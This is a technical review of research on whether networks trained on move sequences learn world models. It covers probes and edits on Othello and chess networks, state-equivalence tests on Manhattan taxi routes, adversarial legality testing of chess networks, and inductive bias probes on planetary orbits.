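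The network cannot have computed the board as a person would, by updating it after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take a layer for each move, up to 60, and the network has only eight. But they found a direction for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting this direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network encodes and uses part of the result of an update.

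The network sometimes predicts the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe read every square correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions often matched first, and increasingly so as the game went on. The pattern remained when they checked only the squares needed to make the moves legal. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be good enough. Yet editing the encoded board after move 30 still worked, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it.

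### Rules for particular squares

In 2024, a group of students in a training programme run by Nanda tried to work out how the network computes the board. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right if the new disc at A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, but the neuron responds regardless of who owns them. Later layers usually correct its mistakes. The neuron does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

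The students also looked at how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, the square is followed by an unbroken line of opposing discs and then one of the player's own. The board has 1,036 such patterns. They found 610 neurons that each detected the patterns for one particular move almost perfectly. Such neurons in just three layers covered 75.2 per cent of all the patterns.

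Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average. In the final layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15 per cent, so these neurons suppress moves that earlier layers have promoted. The students' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also uses a short algorithm.

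That description fits how the network computes the board better than how it chooses legal moves. The A4 rule is a heuristic because it is sometimes wrong, and nobody has counted how many such rules the network needs. The 1,036 patterns are not heuristics, because together they are exactly the legality rule. A network that detected all of them would never make a mistake about which moves a given board allows.

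The patterns also have a short description. Each one consists of a square (6 bits), a direction (3 bits) and a number of opposing discs (3 bits), so a complete list takes about 12,400 bits. A program that loops over squares and directions would be shorter, but a transformer has no loops within a layer, so it has to check every square at once, using separate components for each. A short Othello program compiled into a parallel circuit would also look like many local checks. So even if a network has many local neurons, a short rule might still describe them all.

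Being able to read the board from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses a short update rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found linear board encodings even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, although the encodings were stronger in deeper networks. A single layer cannot update a board move by move, so these one-layer networks must compute the board with some shallower calculation.

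The encoding does not depend much on the network's design. Seven language models trained on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, learned very similar board features, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a measure called unsupervised grounding. This measure does not learn from labelled boards, so the accuracy can't come from a powerful probe learning the answer from its labels. But similar features could come from similar local rules, and the measure doesn't test how a network computes the features or whether it uses them.

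### Chess games between people

Edits worked poorly on an Othello network trained on games between people instead of random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the roughly 130,000 games available were too few, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games written as text. The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents each square held with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained copy.

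Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, without changing the text of the game. After the edit, 92.0 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, up from 40.5 per cent before.

The edit did more than discourage moves by that piece. Only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only because the piece was gone. For example, a queen could move onto a square that a pawn had occupied, which blocking the pawn's moves would not produce. The edit also had side effects, such as making the other pawns harder for the probe to read.

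Human games also depend on the players' skill, which the text does not include. A linear probe on the trained network could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in low-skill games from those in high-skill games and used the difference to change how well the network played. The percentages below are the network's win rates against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

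| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen's explanation for the second row is that 20 random moves look like weak play, so the network continues the game as weak players would. That makes sense for a network trained to predict human games rather than to win them. The explanation also implies that the network's behaviour depends on an estimate of the players' skill as well as the positions of the pieces.

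### Changing the meaning of the commands

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, took a different approach to the worry that a probe works out the state by itself. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. Five examples, each with a starting grid and the resulting grid, came before each program, but the text left out the grids in between. Given new examples, the trained network wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

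Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's activations as it wrote each program. If the activations contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probe had learned to carry them out, a new probe should learn to do so equally well when the commands had different meanings. To test this, they ran the programs again with left and right swapped, then with all five meanings reassigned, and each time trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. The scores below are geometric means of the accuracy on the three features, in per cent.

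| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 2-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, which Jin and Rinard take as evidence that the network itself represents the robot's state. However, the large drop in the last column may instead occur because the reassigned meanings make the states harder to work out from a list of commands. With the reassigned meanings, all five commands move or turn the robot, whereas with the original meanings a probe has to follow only three, because the two marker commands do neither.

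When left and right were swapped, which keeps the difficulty the same, the most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points. We would also expect a small drop if the network did encode the original states, because a mirrored path is easy to calculate from the original one. But the example grids show where the robot should end up under the original meanings, which could help the original probe even if the network had not followed the program step by step. The results therefore give some support to the idea that the network tracks the robot, with the linear probe providing more support than the others. Jin and Rinard did not change any activations, so they did not test whether the network uses what it tracks.

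### What does "model" require?

Li and colleagues' 2025 criteria require only a readable state that affects the output. By this standard, Othello-GPT has a causal world model regardless of how it computes the board. Li and colleagues also say that it uses "brittle heuristics", and they see no contradiction between the two claims.

The philosophical paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with a hidden model of the game's rules as well as the board. The edits support this for the rule that determines which moves are legal, but not for the rule that updates the board after each move.

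*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the opposing view that language models resemble the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which answers every question from an enormous table, or at best rely on heuristics based on shallow correlations. The board edits are strong evidence against the table, because a table of move sequences would have no separate entry for the colour of E4 that one could change to get the right moves for a board no game can reach. The edits are much weaker evidence against heuristics, because local rules could compute the board and a general rule could then use it.

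Mitchell accepts that the board encoding is causal but thinks a world model should also be abstract and efficient to use. On this view, Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions using circles upon circles, than like a mechanical model of the solar system. Mitchell suspects that the network could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board. The trained network has no tokens for the extra squares, so it can't be tested on that board without changes. A fairer test would compare how many games it and a new network need to learn the larger board.

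So the dispute is mostly about whether a model has to be compact, and several measurements could help settle it. The most direct would use the board's symmetry. If Othello-GPT has one general rule copied to many places, the neuron for A4 should have counterparts in the mirrored and rotated positions, and a single formula should relate their weights. If it has unrelated rules, each position will need its own description. The A4 neuron responds only at A4, but this is consistent with both possibilities, since each copy of a general rule would also respond only in its own place.

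Another experiment would test the update rule by editing the encoded board at move 20 and reading it at move 21. If the change persists, the network carries at least part of its board forward. If it disappears, the network probably recomputes the board from the list of moves. Researchers could also look for legal games in which many of the known rules misfire at once. A bag of heuristics should make most of its mistakes in those games, while a network with an exact update rule should not do especially badly on them.

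The students proposed rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they could find. If the rebuilt version matched the network's moves, including its rare illegal ones, the number of bits in its rules would be an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the network's behaviour.

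## Does a network treat different histories that reach the same state alike?

Different sequences of moves can produce the same Othello board. A network that has learned the game should allow the same continuations after each sequence, and researchers can check this from its predictions without looking at its activations.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops such a test for data from a deterministic finite automaton. This kind of generator has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a rule that, for each state and symbol, either gives a single next state or forbids the symbol. Othello is one example. A much smaller one is the walker on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with every walk starting at 3.

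The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, describes the smallest automaton that allows a given set of sequences. Two histories lead to the same state of this automaton exactly when the rules allow the same continuations after both. Positions 2 and 3 are different states because the walker can go left twice only from 3, even though both positions allow the same three next moves. The theorem also limits how compact an automaton for these sequences can be, because the automaton needs at least one state for each group of histories with the same continuations.

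### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton if, after every history, it correctly identifies exactly which symbols can come next. But a model that is nearly always right may have learned almost nothing about the states.

Their example is cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose a model ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column holds up to 1,000 discs, no column is full on (1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3 per cent of boards, and on those boards the model is exactly right about which moves are legal.

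Testing longer sequences of moves can reveal that a network confuses two states, but only if the sequences are legal from one state and not the other. For one pair of boards with the same legal next moves, Vafa and colleagues calculate that the shortest such sequence has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both boards. Their measures therefore focus on the sequences that separate states.

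### Compression and distinction

For two states q₁ and q₂, the boundary is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at the last symbol. A model has a boundary of its own for any two histories s₁ and s₂, made up of the continuations that it accepts after s₁ but rejects after s₂ at the last symbol. Two scores compare them:

- Boundary recall is the fraction of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
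- Boundary precision is the fraction of the model's boundary that is in fact legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

Sequence distinction uses histories that end in different states and gives both scores. Sequence compression uses two histories that end in the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so the model scores 1 if its own boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model of the walker forbids three lefts or three rights in a row and allows everything else. The history "stay" ends at position 3 and the history "left" ends at position 2. Among continuations of up to three moves, the true boundary between these positions has three members: left-left, left-stay-left and stay-left-left. The model accepts all three after "stay". After "left" it rejects left-left, which would make three lefts in a row, but wrongly accepts the other two because the stay interrupts the run, so its recall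 is 1/3. Its precision is 1 because the only continuation in its own boundary, left-left, does separate the two positions.

The histories "left, stay" and "stay, left" both end at position 2. The model accepts "left, left" as a continuation of the first but rejects it as a continuation of the second, so its compression score for this pair is 0.

Both tests are necessary. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is 0 for every pair of different boards.

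### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated turn-by-turn routes between them. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

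The study used three datasets. The first contained the shortest route for each ride (2.9 million sequences). The second contained shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic (31 million sequences). The third contained random walks between random points (91 million sequences, with 4.7 billion tokens). The map is far smaller, since a list of its streets takes about 286,000 bits, with 13 bits for each end of a street and 3 for its direction.

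The networks were transformers, with 89 million parameters for the shortest-route dataset and 1.5 billion for the other two. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
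|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-route networks have low recall partly because of their training. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and the recall test counts this as failing to allow the turn. The random-walk network is a fairer case because its training routes included all kinds of legal turns.

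Its compression score of 0.50 also needs careful interpretation, because rare failures on individual turns could produce it. To test a pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1 per cent after the other history. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0. If the continuations averaged 50 turns, each pair would involve 1,500 checks, and if checks failed independently at a rate of 1 in 2,000, the score would fall to 0.47. With continuations of a single turn, the random-walk network scored 1.00.

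### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm follows a route on the real map until it reaches a turn for which no street exists. It then adds a street in that direction, ending at the nearby intersection that lets the route continue longest. The map from the random-walk network contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and relabelled random turns at the network's error rate. This produced a much cleaner map, so the network's errors are not independent and random.

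In a further test, they replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones that still allowed it to reach the destination. The shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent with random detours at 1 per cent of turns, and to 8 per cent with detours at 10 per cent of turns. The random-walk network still produced 97 per cent valid routes with random detours at half of the turns, and 74 per cent with detours at three quarters of them. When the detours at three quarters of turns were always the ones it considered least likely, 51 per cent of its routes were valid.

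### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk network represents the map well but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it. To find a direction for each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. These directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections.

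They then edited the encoded position to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its goal. The network's next move was correct for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8 per cent when they used random intersections. They also tested the rule for moving between states, which the Othello edits had largely not done. They inserted an intersection's direction, gave the network a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of the streets tested.

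The directions overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection can become more active and make an illegal turn likely. This mostly happens late in long rides that are still far from the goal. States at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 moves from the goal made up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution and 5.4 per cent of the states in the map test, but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves in that test. These errors would also explain why the control with random relabelling looked so different, since a network that represents the wrong position makes turns that fit some other intersection.

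Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. The position was correct at the end of both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the histories fixed but lengthened the continuations by moving the goal farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test therefore measures how well the network tracks its position over the rest of the ride, as well as whether it treats histories that reach the same state alike.

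Their explanation seems right for many of the failures but may not cover them all. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised compression only from 0.524 to 0.691. Two histories could also give the same decoded position but differ elsewhere in the activations in ways that affect later turns.

Longer training probably helps too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because the networks were still improving after the first. With ordinary next-token training, the compression score then reached 0.65, and 85 per cent of routes were valid when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns. Teoh and colleagues also added a second objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and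 the next symbol. This rewards activations that carry everything needed for the next step. It raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller difference in compression between the two objectives, 0.523 against 0.556.

Training a network to predict several turns at once has given mixed results. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the shortest routes. But on random walks, Teoh and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.64, slightly below that of ordinary training.

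### Othello and seating puzzles

On Othello, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The same kind of network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Championship players avoid bad moves, which lowers these scores for the same reason as with the shortest routes. But the second network also did much worse on a detour test that checks only whether moves are legal. With random detours at 10 per cent of moves, 97 per cent of the first network's games remained legal, compared with 5 per cent of the second's.

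The random-game network, which scores nearly perfectly, is the same Othello-GPT whose neurons apply rules for particular squares. A large collection of local rules can evidently treat equivalent histories alike, so high scores on these tests support the behaviour claim but not the brevity claim.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", narrows the possible arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score of the eight models, at 0.53.

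These scores are harder to interpret than those for the taxi networks. The researchers could not see token probabilities, so they asked the models whether a further statement was possible, using five statements for each pair of histories. A model that judged each statement correctly nine times out of ten, with independent errors, would give matching answers for both histories on all five statements only 37 per cent of the time. Low compression may therefore reflect ordinary reasoning errors in these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, as much as a failure to recognise equivalent states.

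### What counts as an allowed continuation?

A transformer gives every symbol a nonzero probability, so the tests need a threshold below which a continuation counts as rejected. Vafa and colleagues used a threshold of 1 per cent, then repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds on smaller samples. These are the results for the random-walk network.

| Lowest accepted probability | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
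|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold gives a perfect score on all three measures, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that their result is stable. But the network's scores depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.01 per cent, the network distinguishes almost all different states and passes four fifths of the compression tests. With a fixed threshold, a trivial difference can also count as a failure, for example when a legal turn has a probability of 1.1 per cent after one history and 0.9 per cent after another.

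### Chess games designed to cause mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the threshold is ad hoc and propose a test without one, which looks only at the network's most probable move. They call a network "sound" if this move is legal after every legal history, so a single counterexample shows that it is unsound. They don't require the network to allow every legal move, because learning a language exactly from examples is impossible in general, even for finite automata.

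An adversary plays White against the network and wins if the network answers with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The adversary may only make legal moves. Its strongest strategy looks one step ahead: for each legal move a after the history s, it finds the illegal reply b to which the network gives the most probability, and then it plays the move for which this probability is highest:

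a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ].

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. The networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games. Each test started from one of 1,000 openings taken from the network's own training data. The table gives the percentage of games in which each of three networks, all trained on ordinary next-token prediction, made an illegal move.

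| How White chooses its moves | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.4 | 67.3 | 10.7 |
| The network's own favourite legal move | 41.9 | 17.2 | 28.7 |
| The legal move the network finds least likely | 94.6 | 51.6 | about 7 |
| The move that most misleads a board probe | 88.6 | 54.1 | about 6 |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 99.6 | 97.2 | about 39 |

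None of the 24 networks was sound. The least-likely-move strategy, which is the same as Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours, did little or no better than random play. A network that handles these detours may therefore still fail against an opponent that searches for its mistakes.

In about half of its failures against the strongest adversary, the network trained on 10 million random games wrongly predicted that the game had ended. These are real errors, since every game in that dataset ended according to the rules. By contrast, 70 per cent of the human games used for training ended early, usually by resignation. When White played the moves ranked highest by the network trained on these games, most of that network's failures were wrongly predicted endings, so they may reflect the habits of human players more than the network's grasp of chess.

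### Data and training objectives

More training data made the networks harder to defeat for every kind of game and objective. The network trained on human games seemed by far the hardest to defeat, but the openings in that test came from its own training data. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 20 random legal moves instead, the strongest adversary's success rate rose from about 39 to 66.7 per cent, and with 60 it reached 86.4 per cent. They suggest that a network trained on good play steers games back to familiar positions, which hides the gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

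They also trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all legal continuations instead of predicting the move actually played. With 10 million random games, this lengthened the average game against the strongest adversary from 51.5 to 81.4 moves. But these networks often failed suddenly after move 150, the length of the longest training game, so their overall failure rates were higher.

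Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden failures as evidence that the networks do not use an abstract board that is independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation for at least some of the failures is that the networks had a separate learned code for each position in the sequence, and the codes beyond the training length had never been trained. Networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes position differently, could still make legal moves past 150, although they too became less reliable there and were even less sound overall.

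### Does the chess network use the board that a probe reads?

If the network chose its moves from the board that a probe reads, misleading the probe should cause illegal moves. An adversary designed to mislead the probe increased its errors, but was less effective than random play at causing illegal moves in all three networks in the table. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14.4 per cent of the illegal moves that the adversary caused would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too.

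Training the network and the probe together made the probe almost perfect on the large datasets but barely affected soundness. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which change to the final-layer activations would improve the probe and which would improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular. They conclude that the board readings have little causal connection to the moves.

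These results appear to conflict with Karvonen, who removed a piece from a chess network's encoded board and found that the moves changed to fit. Both could be true, because Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, whose activations are converted directly into move probabilities. Earlier layers could have used the board to choose a move and left a copy of it in directions that no longer affect the move. Balogh and Jelasity's results are still good evidence against relying on a last-layer probe to judge whether a network follows the rules. Testing whether the board affects the moves in these networks would require editing it in the earlier layers.

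## Does a network trained on data from one law apply that law to new tasks?

The tests on taxi routes and chess games evaluate a network's predictions on the task it was trained on. A network could pass them without being able to use the state for any other task. Someone who knows Manhattan can learn a new fact about an intersection and apply it whichever route they took there.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into a test, the inductive bias probe. The researcher fine-tunes the network, training it further on a small dataset for a new task, and then looks at how it extrapolates. The probes in earlier sections instead read a variable from the activations. Many functions fit a few examples but give different answers for other inputs, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose. A network that has learned a particular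 state should tend to choose functions of that state.

### Two scores on four inputs

The researcher first proposes a state φ(x) for every input x, such as the Othello board that results from the moves x. Next come many small datasets, each of which gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that inputs in the same state always share a label. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each dataset D and records its predictions m_D(x) for other inputs. The two scores are

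R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),
D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

where the probabilities run over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states. Neither score asks whether a prediction is correct, because a small dataset leaves the labels of many states open.

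Suppose inputs a and b lead to one state, and c and d to another. There are four equally likely ways to label the two states. Each dataset contains only a and c, and the network has to extrapolate to b and d. The middle columns show the predictions for a, b, c and d, in that order.

| What the network does | Labels 0, 0 | Labels 0, 1 | Labels 1, 0 | Labels 1, 1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
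| Uses the true states | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pairs a with d and b with c | 0000 | 0110 | 1001 | 1111 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Gives every input the label of a | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |

The first network is perfect, but its D-IB is only 1/2 because two different states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The third network, like the Connect-4 model that ignores the board, gets a perfect score on one measure and 0 on the other.

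### From orbits to forces

The best-known use of the test concerns planets. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force between the planet and its star,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits can make the same step.

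They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

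The inductive bias probe used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the system's state (relative position, relative velocity and masses). Since these outputs are numbers instead of labels, the probe compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the network extrapolated from the state, pairs of inputs with similar oracle predictions would also have similar network predictions. But the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

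They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces, using 1 per cent of the true force vectors on the planets of our solar system as training data. It predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

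The experiment doesn't fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned network on the same kind of system. If the predictions followed a stable law, even a strange one, the search should have found similar formulas each time. Five unrelated formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits the predictions well and that the search fitted the irregularities in each sample.

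The oracle in the force experiment predicts a force by looking up the two most similar states in its training data, so it also uses no laws of physics. A network could therefore have passed this test without containing anything like Newton's formula, as long as it encoded the masses and positions and extrapolated smoothly from them.

Three language models from 2025 also produced wrong formulas in a small experiment. The prompt included the planet's whole path and ten force magnitudes, but it labelled the magnitudes only as "outcomes". The models' training data certainly included Newton's law, so they failed to recognise that it applied.

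### Walkers and boards

Vafa and colleagues also used the walker on a line, varying the number of positions from two to five. After the networks were trained on 10 million tokens of random walks, their top predictions were always legal on the line with five positions. The networks did well on the inductive bias probe when the line had two or three positions, but their scores fell as the line grew longer.

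The table shows scores for five positions and for Othello. In each cell, the first figure is for a network fine-tuned from random weights, and the second is for one that had first learned next-token prediction. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer, similar designs.

| Design | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
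| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line task, training made every design treat equivalent histories more alike. The transformer improved the least and was the only design that became worse at telling positions apart. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than the untrained one on either measure, even though 99.9 per cent of its top predictions were legal moves.

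D-IB is hard to interpret on its own. The untrained RNN has the highest D-IB on Othello because it gives nearly unrelated labels to different histories, including those that lead to the same board. A network that encoded the board perfectly could also have a low D-IB. The test boards came from different orderings of the same ten opening moves, so many of them must differ by only a few discs, and the network might extrapolate from one board to a similar one.

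The R-IB of 0.70 is clearer evidence that the transformer does not rely only on the board, because a network that did would give the same prediction for any two histories that lead to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

### Do the scores predict transfer?

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better R-IB and D-IB scores are also better at learning other tasks about the board. They fine-tuned the ten Othello networks to judge which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs on the edge. They then correlated the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) with performance on each task. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97, but they are reported without signs.

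Recalculating from the published scores gives correlations between the ratio and accuracy of −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 on the three tasks, which match the paper's unsigned figures almost exactly in size. The networks with higher ratios were therefore less accurate, which is the opposite of what the paper's argument needs. The untrained RNN accounts for much of this, since its ratio is about 23 and no other network's exceeds 5. But the correlation is also about −0.6 or lower on every task among the five trained networks alone. With so few networks, these correlations don't show that a good score harms transfer, but they remove the evidence that it helps.

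Training on Othello moves helped with all three tasks, for every network design. The transformer's accuracy at judging which colour has more discs rose from 75 to 96 per cent, so it had learned something useful about the board that its scores on random labels did not reveal. Random labels may be a harsher test than most tasks anyone would want a network to learn, because a random label can change completely when one disc changes colour, whereas the disc count depends on the board in a regular way.

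### Grouping states by their legal moves

If the networks do not extrapolate from the true state, they may use the next-token partition, which groups states by their legal moves. To test this, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states that share the same legal moves and pairs that do not. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.62 for the others. On the line, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. In both settings, all five designs were worse at distinguishing states with the same legal moves.

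However, states with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways. On the line, the three middle positions, which share the same legal moves, are an average of 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3. A network that represented the position correctly but treated nearby positions alike would show the same gap. A better test would compare pairs that are equally far apart, such as positions 2 and 3, which have the same legal moves, and positions 1 and 2, which have different ones.

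Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. We would expect this if the networks kept mainly what they needed to predict legal moves. To be more certain, we would need to know how often a board with the same number of random errors also allows the same moves as the true board.

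These results are compatible with linear probes decoding almost every Othello square correctly, because the board can be present in a network's activations without being what the network generalises from. A probe learns which directions to use from many labelled boards, whereas a network in the inductive bias test has to find them from 100 arbitrary labels.

### Could fine-tuning have erased the physics?

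Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the test may damage what it is meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. Each method was tested on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
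|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, and individual units there became less correlated with the planet's speed and its distance from the star. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, while the stars in the original training data had a wide range of masses. They argue that the network discarded variables it no longer needed.

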